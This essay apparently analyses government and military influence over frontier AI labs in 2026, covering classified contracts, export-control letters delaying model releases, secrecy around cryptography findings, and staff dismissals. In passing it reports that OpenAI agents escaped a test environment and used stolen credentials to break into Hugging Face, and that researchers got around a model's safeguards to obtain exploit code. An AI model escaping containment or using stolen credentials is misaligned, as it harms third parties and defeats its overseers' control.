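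No public report confirms that classified training of a frontier lab's model has begun. The memorandum's secure computing facilities and data exchanges would make such training easier, and Los Alamos has proposed building models with data from weapons tests. But a plan from one unnamed official is fairly weak evidence of what the Department will do, and the Department could start classified training without announcing it.

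### Why depth matters more than the number of contracts

Eight hosting agreements can leave a lab's research almost unchanged. Most employees can still find out what the company is able to build, because the military has the same model as everyone else or an older version. They won't know what officers use it for, which may matter a great deal for other reasons, but they and outside evaluators can test its hacking skill or its knowledge of biology.

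More contracts may even weaken the military's reason to control any one lab. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whoever supplied it. If officers can switch from Claude to ChatGPT, they can tolerate a supplier that refuses their requests. Switching would be harder after a model had been trained on their secrets for a year, because they would have to train a competitor's model on the same material. Classified training would therefore give the Department a stronger motive to keep hold of the lab's engineers and next model.

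Who can examine a model adapted for classified work depends largely on who adapted it. If the lab trains the variant itself on unclassified examples, its safety team can still examine the result. Outsiders can learn less, because published tests of the commercial model may not apply to a variant that refuses fewer requests.

A single classified training project could keep some of a lab's knowledge from its own board. Directors without clearances would have to vote on a model without being able to learn what it can do, and cleared directors could not tell them. Most safety staff and outside testers would also lack access to this information. The British AI Security Institute, which confirmed Mythos's hacking ability, belongs to a foreign government and would need special permission to test a secret American model.

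One serious objection to treating classified training as the decisive threshold is that training on secrets doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous. A model that has memorised the positions of ships is no better at designing a pathogen. The objection holds for many kinds of data, but probably not for some of the most dangerous. Records of how the NSA breaks into networks might well make a model better at hacking, and nuclear test data might make one better at weapons design.

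The other objection is that secret programmes have their own overseers, such as inspectors general and congressional committees, and that labs can get clearances for safety researchers, as OpenAI says it has. These people could do good work, but Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, could not get the terms of contracts for commercial models. That gives little reason to expect Congress to hear much about a classified model.

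Classified information can also influence a lab's main research even if no model is trained on it. The Intercept's documents show that the 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed the Department to brief the companies on missions and threats in order to "inform development / release of technologies". A manager might change a research plan after such a briefing and be unable to tell the researchers why. The contracts don't show that this has happened.

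### What to measure

A few measurements would show how deep a lab's classified work goes. Very little of the information is public.

| Measure | What would point to a military site | What outsiders can find |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff with clearances | Researchers on the main model need one | Job advertisements, but no reliable totals |
| Share of computing used for classified training | It approaches what the lab spends on its main model | Perhaps budgets for government facilities; no figures from labs |
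| Lead of classified models over public ones | A classified model can do something important months earlier | Some release and delivery dates, officials' remarks |
| Access for safety staff and directors | Nobody responsible for safety can test the model | OpenAI's statement that cleared safety researchers take part, without numbers |

The share of staff with security clearances needs to be broken down by team, because 5% matters little if they all install software at military bases but a lot if they design the training of the next model. Computing used for classified work also needs to be divided between training models and answering questions, because a busy hosted model could use many chips even if no model is being trained on classified data.

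How far classified models are ahead of public ones is the best of these measures for testing the civilian-first premise, and the only one with some public data. OpenAI released o3 to subscribers about a month before Los Alamos received it. The NSA was using Mythos at least 51 days before the public got a version, and that version had hacking blocked. But Anthropic's own staff had Mythos before the NSA did. The civilian-first order would truly be reversed if a classified model could do something that no lab's uncleared researchers had yet seen.

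Officials could run the same tests of programming, hacking and biology on the best classified model and the best public one, and publish only which did better and by how much. The tests would have to leave out questions about classified information, since a model trained on it would have an unfair advantage. The memorandum already orders agencies to write standard test methods. Governments may be reluctant to publish even the result, because adversaries would want to know it too, but they could share it with a few cleared people outside the Department.

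OpenAI rates a 1 for its classified work with the Department, a military body. Under its published terms, OpenAI engineers support the Department's use of commercial models, and OpenAI can end the contract if the Department breaks it. The strongest case for a 2 is that OpenAI has promised to involve cleared safety researchers and may receive secret briefings that inform its development work. If the same people also shape the main model, secrecy rules already affect the main research teams. Anthropic also rates a 1 for its work on Claude Gov, and Google and xAI probably do too, though the evidence for them is weaker.

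If a separate team did classified training on a copy of a lab's main model, that alone would not raise any of these ratings, because the scale covers only the main model. The training could still produce the first dangerous capability that civilians don't know about, so a rating of 1 should always come with a note on the depth of the classified work. For these four labs, there is public evidence of hosting and adaptation.

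## Government control over which models are released

Classified contracts give officials a say in which models soldiers and spies use, but not in what a lab sells to everyone else. In June 2026 the US government also intervened in public releases, keeping Anthropic's newest model from the public for 19 days and OpenAI's for 13.

### A voluntary preview with a secret threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after weeks of infighting in the administration over how strict and mandatory it should be. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier draft would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before release. The final version limited that access to 30 days.

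The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting several civilian officials, sets the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". In *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the law firm Cooley interprets the order as also letting the director designate individual models. It contrasts the secret benchmark with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act.

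A developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose the first outside users, called "trusted partners" in the order. The 30 days come before those partners receive the model, not before its public release.

One section of the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

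### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cited a copy seen by Bloomberg.

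Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everybody. Its older models kept working. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

The letter relied on a broad legal meaning of "export". Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it (a "deemed export"). Commerce can also send an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for something the published rules don't restrict. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular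 Chinese customers. Commerce had never before sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That regulation concerns foreign militaries, so citing it does not indicate that the American military was behind the letter.

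Mayer Brown considered both the directive's target and its method new. Earlier rules had covered a model's weights or source code, but never the model itself. The Commerce Department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think the department lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

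The customer may have had a good case, but it did little to help Anthropic in June. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, much sooner than a court would normally reach a final judgment, so officials could use a legally doubtful order to keep a model off the market for as long as they wanted.

### What Anthropic changed to get Fable back

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had prompted the model to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every older model that Anthropic then tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, foreigners could still get elsewhere any hacking ability that the ban denied them.

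Officials gave a different account. One told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had been unwilling to address the concerns and had damaged the government's trust. Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler credited such assessments to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's own account of CAISI's view, but it casts some doubt on Kessler's explanation.

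Access came back in stages. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A third letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

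By then Anthropic had changed Fable 5, which relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming work. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, and a share of its computing power for government testing and research.

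Anthropic had worked with government testers for almost two years and might have offered some of this anyway. The new classifier is better evidence of official influence because it blocks behaviour that Anthropic considered routine defensive work. Lutnick wrote that the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

### OpenAI's limited preview

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before releasing it.

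OpenAI agreed, and the next day it launched a preview for about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) described the companies as approved by the government, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that their participation "has been shared with the government". Approving a list of customers is a much greater power than receiving one. OpenAI's announcement also said that the company was limiting the launch at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

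CAISI then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted." But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI itself had spoken of a green light. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during talks with officials including Lutnick and the treasury secretary.

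| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who intervened | Commerce Department | Two White House offices, with Commerce involved in the talks |
| Form | An order, with a threat of penalties | A request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Public access lost or delayed | 19 days | 13 days |
| What the company changed | A new classifier and promises of early access | "Many changes", which Altman did not list in public reports of the interview |

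OpenAI had been working with the administration on this release since before Commerce ordered Anthropic's model off the market, so its cooperation can't be explained only by fear of a similar order. Axios' source also said that officials stepped in because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". This is some evidence against the suspicion, mentioned by Just Security, that the government singled Anthropic out because of its quarrel with the Department of War. But the government still treated the two companies differently, since it made a request of OpenAI rather than issuing an order as it had with Anthropic.

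### A framework that nobody may photograph

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not reveal what was in it. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret, but not the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that officials presented the framework on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to it. Axios reported in September that nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the document, so the companies have been working largely from memory.

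Outsiders know about the framework only from people who attended the meetings or were briefed on them. These people told Axios that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition, and one source summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean".

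During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. It is unclear from the accounts whether those limits apply to government employees, the lab's employees or both. If they apply to the lab's employees, officials would have a say in who can use a model inside the company that made it, giving them some control over custody as well as release. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for the public instead of early versions, which reduces how much earlier than the public the government can get access.

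OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September shows how hard it has become to tell who controls a release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. It had already slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy.

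From outside, this looks much like the GPT-5.6 preview, except that OpenAI gave its own policy as the reason. The public learned from OpenAI that the government had asked for the June delay. If a company and the government both kept quiet about such a request, a staged release would look like ordinary caution. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to anyone but the newest Mythos only to vetted organisations. This is equally ambiguous, because the company was already restricting Mythos before the order existed.

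The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to the British AI Security Institute, which has tested Mythos.

### Licensing in all but name

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress think tank, makes the fullest argument that the United States now licenses frontier models. Conner accepts that no single step created such a system, but argues that officials now influence the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to any lab that refuses to cooperate. He also warns that a president could secretly give one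 party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

Testimony from Kessler, the head of export control, supports the claim that companies face a threat. Asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward, he answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. The programme is not very voluntary if companies that stay out face that prospect.

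The White House can point to the order's wording, which rules out mandatory licensing, and to its statement that companies alone make decisions about releases. The wording protects labs less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials may do under that section of the order. Lutnick's letter relied on export law, which the order does not affect.

The exemption for open models is a better argument against Conner. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wanted to license dangerous AI would be unlikely to exempt open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes a source who said the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". It also quotes experts who fear that the framework favours Chinese labs, which make many of the best open models. The exemption may not last, since The Daily Signal (2026) reported that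 officials were considering extending the framework to open models. The exemption also does little to help OpenAI or Anthropic, whose best models are closed.

A true licensing law makes it illegal to release a model without permission. A lab that ignored the framework would break no publicly known rule, but it could receive a letter like Anthropic's the same day, and ignoring the letter would be a crime. The White House is therefore right about the framework's legal form, and Conner is mostly right about its effect, at least for a lab with a lot to lose.

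Labs also lack protections that a licensing law would normally give them, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. RUSI sees a broader shift in which decisions about access to frontier AI are quietly moving out of open political debate. Most of the critics would still give the government some power over releases. Anthropic's June statement supported a power to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law, and Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change, which is for Commerce to publish the technical features that make a model subject to controls.

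The government's control over releases may be weaker next time. Lutnick's letter shut Fable 5 down completely only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. A lab that could verify nationality could keep selling to Americans, although it would have to cut off access for foreign customers and its own foreign employees.

### A civilian power with a military threshold

Nearly all the officials who held up models in June were civilians. Kessler told the committee that an is-informed letter needs no formal approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which do review ordinary export licence applications. The Pentagon therefore had less formal say over Fable 5 than it would have had over a routine export. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month after the White House imposed limits, which suggests that the agency was not directing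 events.

The NSA's formal role came after the two June delays. The threshold wasn't due until August, so it can't have caused them, though officials may well have asked the agency's opinion. A model that crosses the threshold becomes eligible for a review that the lab can decline, so crossing it doesn't block a release.

The director of the NSA, a military intelligence agency, now decides which models are dangerous enough to review, and could change the threshold without the public noticing. The NSA also has its own interest in these decisions, because it breaks into foreign networks and would like an early look at the best hacking models. If Commerce began sending export letters whenever a lab declined to submit a model that the NSA had designated, the NSA would in effect control releases. Signs of this would include an export letter that cites a designation, or testimony that the NSA had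 asked for a letter.

Anthropic and OpenAI trained these models, and their employees used them before any government official did. Neither delay changed that, but a delay lengthens the period in which only the lab, the government and a few chosen companies have a new capability.

The framework also does not restrict the lab's own use of the model. It has no process for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before its release, a gap that Axios reported had been exposed when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

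Lutnick's first letter was an exception because it restricted access within the company. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use models that some of them had presumably helped to build. During that time, Anthropic was also at level 2 for custody of model weights, because an official was deciding which of its staff could have access.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rated a 2 for control over release since June 2026. The Commerce Department and the White House, both civilian, hold the power. Fable 5 was at level 3 from 12 to 30 June, when Anthropic needed official permission and could not refuse the order. Kessler's warning is the main reason to consider a lasting 3, and it would be convincing if Commerce used export controls against a lab merely for skipping the preview. OpenAI's own decision to slow GPT-6 Astra suggests a 1, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could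 set its own pace if officials objected.

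## What AI labs may publish and what their staff may say

Officials can delay a model's release without having any say over what the lab's researchers write. Labs also withhold papers to protect commercial secrets, so a missing paper is weak evidence of military control unless outsiders know who wanted it withheld.

The most useful indicator is who can lift the restriction. OpenAI could let an engineer explain its training methods at a conference, but no manager there could let the engineer read out a classified document. The penalty for breaking the rule is another clue. An employee who reveals a company's secrets usually faces dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit, while someone who reveals classified information about codes can go to prison for up to ten years, even if the employer approved.

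A criminal penalty for disclosure can be a misleading indicator, because stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) mentions the indictment of a Chinese national accused of plotting to steal AI technology from Google. The government brought the case, but the secret belonged to Google, which could have made the same disclosure lawful by agreeing to it. Secrecy is commercial when the company's consent is enough to permit disclosure, and becomes state secrecy when an official must also agree.

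### The laws that can close a field

The harshest of these laws is the Atomic Energy Act. It creates a category called restricted data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use to generate energy. Such information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even someone who has never worked for the government, and stays so until officials declassify it. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's writer, Howard Morland, had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on whether a private person's own ideas can be secret from the moment of creation.

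AI research is not restricted data, but a bomb design worked out by an AI model presumably would be. The government's nuclear secrecy already affects labs in a small way. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, tested the company's models for nuclear risks and shared only high-level results with it. Because of this secrecy, Anthropic does not fully know what its own models can do in this narrow field.

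The government can also impose secrecy through the patent system. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies may review patent applications, and the patent office must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if an agency finds that publication would harm national security. The order can cover inventions that the government neither paid for nor owns. It lasts a year, and the agency can keep renewing it. Breaking it can mean two years in prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order covering an encryption device, protested publicly and got it lifted within months. An AI lab can mostly avoid these orders by not applying for patents.

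The Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It had already used them on AI in January 2020, when it restricted exports of one kind of software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. Export controls can also cover unpublished technical knowledge, but they generally exempt published information and research intended for publication, so neither measure should have stopped anyone from publishing a paper.

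NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan issued in 1985, states that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification if national security requires control. It protects frontier labs less than universities because it covers federally funded work and excludes proprietary research, which is most of what a frontier lab does. A president can also replace it at any time.

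Labs get more protection from President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification, which lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A discovery that a company makes with its own money and computers does not normally qualify, but it can if a contract gives the government control of the results.

Export controls are therefore the clearest case of the government using one of these tools on AI developers. Outsiders cannot know how many AI inventions are under patent secrecy orders, because the inventors are barred from describing them. Officials could also have asked a lab to withhold a paper without invoking any law. Arnold, who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, proposes a much broader classification system that would treat high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets, with clearances for staff.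 The proposal implies that existing law does not already do this.

### Two results that a military might have suppressed

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the manuscripts formed 372 families of related results, that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

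From the manuscripts, a foreign intelligence service can now judge how good OpenAI's unreleased model is, how little computing power it needs and roughly how often it succeeds. If each family answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%. A military that controlled OpenAI would have had good reason to keep this information secret, even though most generals would not care about the theorems themselves.

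A result closer to military work had appeared 17 days earlier. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the extreme difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Anyone who can recover them can read the encrypted messages. Cryptographers have long measured progress against a public list of these products, and on 19 September Stephen Weis, an Anthropic employee, used Claude to find the primes for the 896-bit number on that list. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), published on a personal website, gives both primes, and anyone can check them by multiplying.

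Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics chips (GPUs), according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so roughly 1,100 chips were working at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that ordinary computers still cannot break 2,048-bit keys, a common size today. The standard formula for the best published method suggests that breaking one would take about 35 billion times as much work as Weis's run. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, the job would take about a billion GPU-years.

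The RSA result is only modest evidence that Anthropic's staff can publish freely. The NSA's work includes breaking codes, so if it controlled Anthropic, it might have told Weis to keep quiet about getting this result with idle machines. But that would have achieved little, because an engineer at another company had broken the previous record 16 days earlier, also with an AI agent. OpenAI's manuscripts are better evidence, because only OpenAI could have revealed what that model can do.

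Both disclosures are weak evidence because the companies and their employees chose what to disclose. OpenAI published nothing about most of the 4,000 problems. The model presumably failed on nearly all of those, but if it had solved one that helps to break codes, OpenAI could have withheld the answer without anyone noticing. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reported that researchers also complained that the model was closed. Mathematicians can check a published proof, but they can't run the model to see what else it finds.

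### Weaknesses in encryption that nobody will describe

Two months later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates. OpenAI may therefore have made its discovery either before or after it posted the manuscripts.

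That same week, Anthropic had been quite open about a different result, on lattice cryptography, a leading type of cryptography designed to resist future quantum computers. It gave its findings to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group that reviews breaks in cryptography, found that the new attack needs vastly more computation than older ones against current standards. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a copy before publication, withheld the details so as not to "be rude to the authors", according to Constantin's *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (2026). Anthropic could lift this restriction, and anyone who broke it faced embarrassment.

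The same test gives no clear answer for the undisclosed weaknesses. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or explained whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. The companies described "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with the government, but did not say who makes the final decision. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who confirmed having been briefed and added, "No, we can’t give you all the details yet." He could have been withholding them because the briefing was classified, because of a confidentiality agreement, or as a favour to the discoverers.

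Ordinary security practice explains much of the silence. Someone who finds a flaw in software normally tells the maker and waits for a repair before publishing. This flaw is in the mathematics, so it can't be repaired, and users have to switch to different encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, and slower organisations could take years. The secrecy could therefore last much longer than for a software bug.

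Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on 2 December the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to switch faster, and joined two civilian bodies in a public statement about the discoveries. An unpublished weakness might help the NSA read foreign communications, so if the agency had wanted only to exploit these findings, it would have said nothing. The statement also warned foreign targets. But targets that are slow to switch will remain vulnerable, and it is unclear how long the government has known about the weaknesses.

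The companies also argued publicly against slowing legitimate cryptography research, saying that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway. Labs that had already lost the right to do or publish such work would have little reason to argue this. However, the companies are adding safeguards so that their models, including internal ones, won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could limit what academics discover using the models, even without restrictions on what academics may publish.

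American cryptographers have had a voluntary arrangement with the NSA before. In 1981 a panel that included academics and an NSA official recommended that researchers send the agency their papers before publication, with no legal duty to do so. Davida, a panel member who had fought the secrecy order three years earlier, dissented. Authors can refuse the agency's requests under such a system, but they may not feel free to if they know it can ask for a secrecy order.

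### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI punished employees in a dispute over what they could share with outsiders. In July, its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

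Chan (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, so outsiders can't tell which side is right.

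Both accounts describe corporate secrecy. OpenAI wrote the rules, judged the breach and chose the penalty. It could also have authorised the contact, since it had invited METR in. The three researchers then argued their case publicly under their own names. If the information had been classified, discussing it could have put them in prison, METR's staff might also have faced legal trouble, and OpenAI would have had to report the leak to the government. Neither account mentions classified information, legal trouble or a report to the government. No evidence connects the dismissals to the expectations of OpenAI's government customers, though those expectations could conceivably have made the company stricter with information.

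A company can frighten its staff into silence without military involvement. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI. If that is true, evaluators will hear less from employees, and the claim that a lab's staff can speak about dangerous work is weaker than it was in September. A later change to state secrecy would also be harder to notice, because staff would already be speaking less openly.

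### What a change to state secrecy would look like

Most of the likely signs also have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Ordinary explanation | What would point to state secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| A new model has no system card | The lab is late or considers the model minor | Several labs leave out the same subject, or one cites national security |
| Researchers stop publishing | They changed jobs, or the lab is protecting a commercial lead | Authors at rival labs fall silent on one subject but keep publishing on others |
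| Outside evaluators publish less | The labs imposed stricter contracts | Evaluators need clearances, or an agency reviews their reports |
| Former employees won't discuss their work | They fear a lawsuit | They explain that the company's permission isn't enough |

Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview even though it was not selling the model to the public, so a lab can describe the dangers of a model it withholds. But a single missing card proves little, since OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. A stated reason for leaving something out would be more informative. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, allows large developers to cut material from their safety publications to protect trade secrets or national security, but requires them to describe the cuts and justify them as far as they can. If a lab's justifications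 changed from trade secrets to national security, that would be good evidence of a change in who controls the information.

The next system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic are also worth checking for cryptography results. Both companies have said they test their models' cryptographic ability before release. If both omit the results, they may have agreed to do so between themselves, or officials may have asked them to.

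Missing papers have exposed a secret weapons programme before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. Flyorov was right, but the silence had begun before the army took charge of the bomb project that year. From 1940 American physicists voluntarily sent such papers to a committee of scientists, which held many of them back. A count of papers in 1941 would have shown the gap but not who had created it.

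Evaluators are easier to watch than authors, because there are few of them and they publish under their own names. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident is a baseline for comparison. If OpenAI had a similar incident next year and only evaluators with clearances could investigate it, or if METR had to submit its report to an agency before publishing, an official would decide what the public learns about a private company's accident. The classified benchmark that the NSA uses to pick models for government review is a step in that direction, since people without clearances can't check it.

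OpenAI and Anthropic each rate a 1 for limits on publication. They consult the government about the undisclosed weaknesses, apparently by choice, and both have recently published results that a military might have wanted to suppress. The NSA, a military body, is involved, along with civilian agencies. The case for a 2 is that neither company may feel able to publish over an official's objection, after export controls took Anthropic's models off the market in June. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 5 December Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also reminded the labs of their commitment in a White House accord to act responsibly. Evidence that officials had stopped a lab from publishing the weaknesses would justify a 2. The October dismissals don't affect the rating, because neither side has said that an official was involved.

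## How much AI labs depend on military money

A lab whose managers are free to refuse a military order may still comply if it depends on the military's money. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Actual payments can be far lower. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award, it committed just under $2 million.

Anthropic's agreement was for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Two labs on those terms would together receive at most $200 million a year. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, put the combined annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion in July 2026. Military money would then be at most 0.2% of their revenue, or 0.4% if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million on each agreement in a single year.

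The $100 million looks even smaller next to Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company took in $16.8 billion from July to September 2026, or about $183 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $100 million in roughly 13 hours.

The Department of War has not said what it will pay under the classified network agreements of May 2026, but its budget gives a rough limit. According to *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, an essay on the economics of military work, the department requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. Much of that is for drones. If a tenth of the total went to OpenAI and Anthropic, they would get $1.34 billion, or about 1.3% of their combined revenue in July.

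Companies that really do live on government money look very different:

| Company | Period | Revenue | Government share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion, or $67 billion annualised | At most 0.15% | $100 million a year from the Pentagon agreement, if it had continued |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | At most 1.5% | The full $200 million ceiling, paid in one year |
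| Palantir | 2025 | $4.48 billion | 53.7% | All government customers |
| Lockheed Martin | 2024 | $71 billion | 92.5% | Government contracts |

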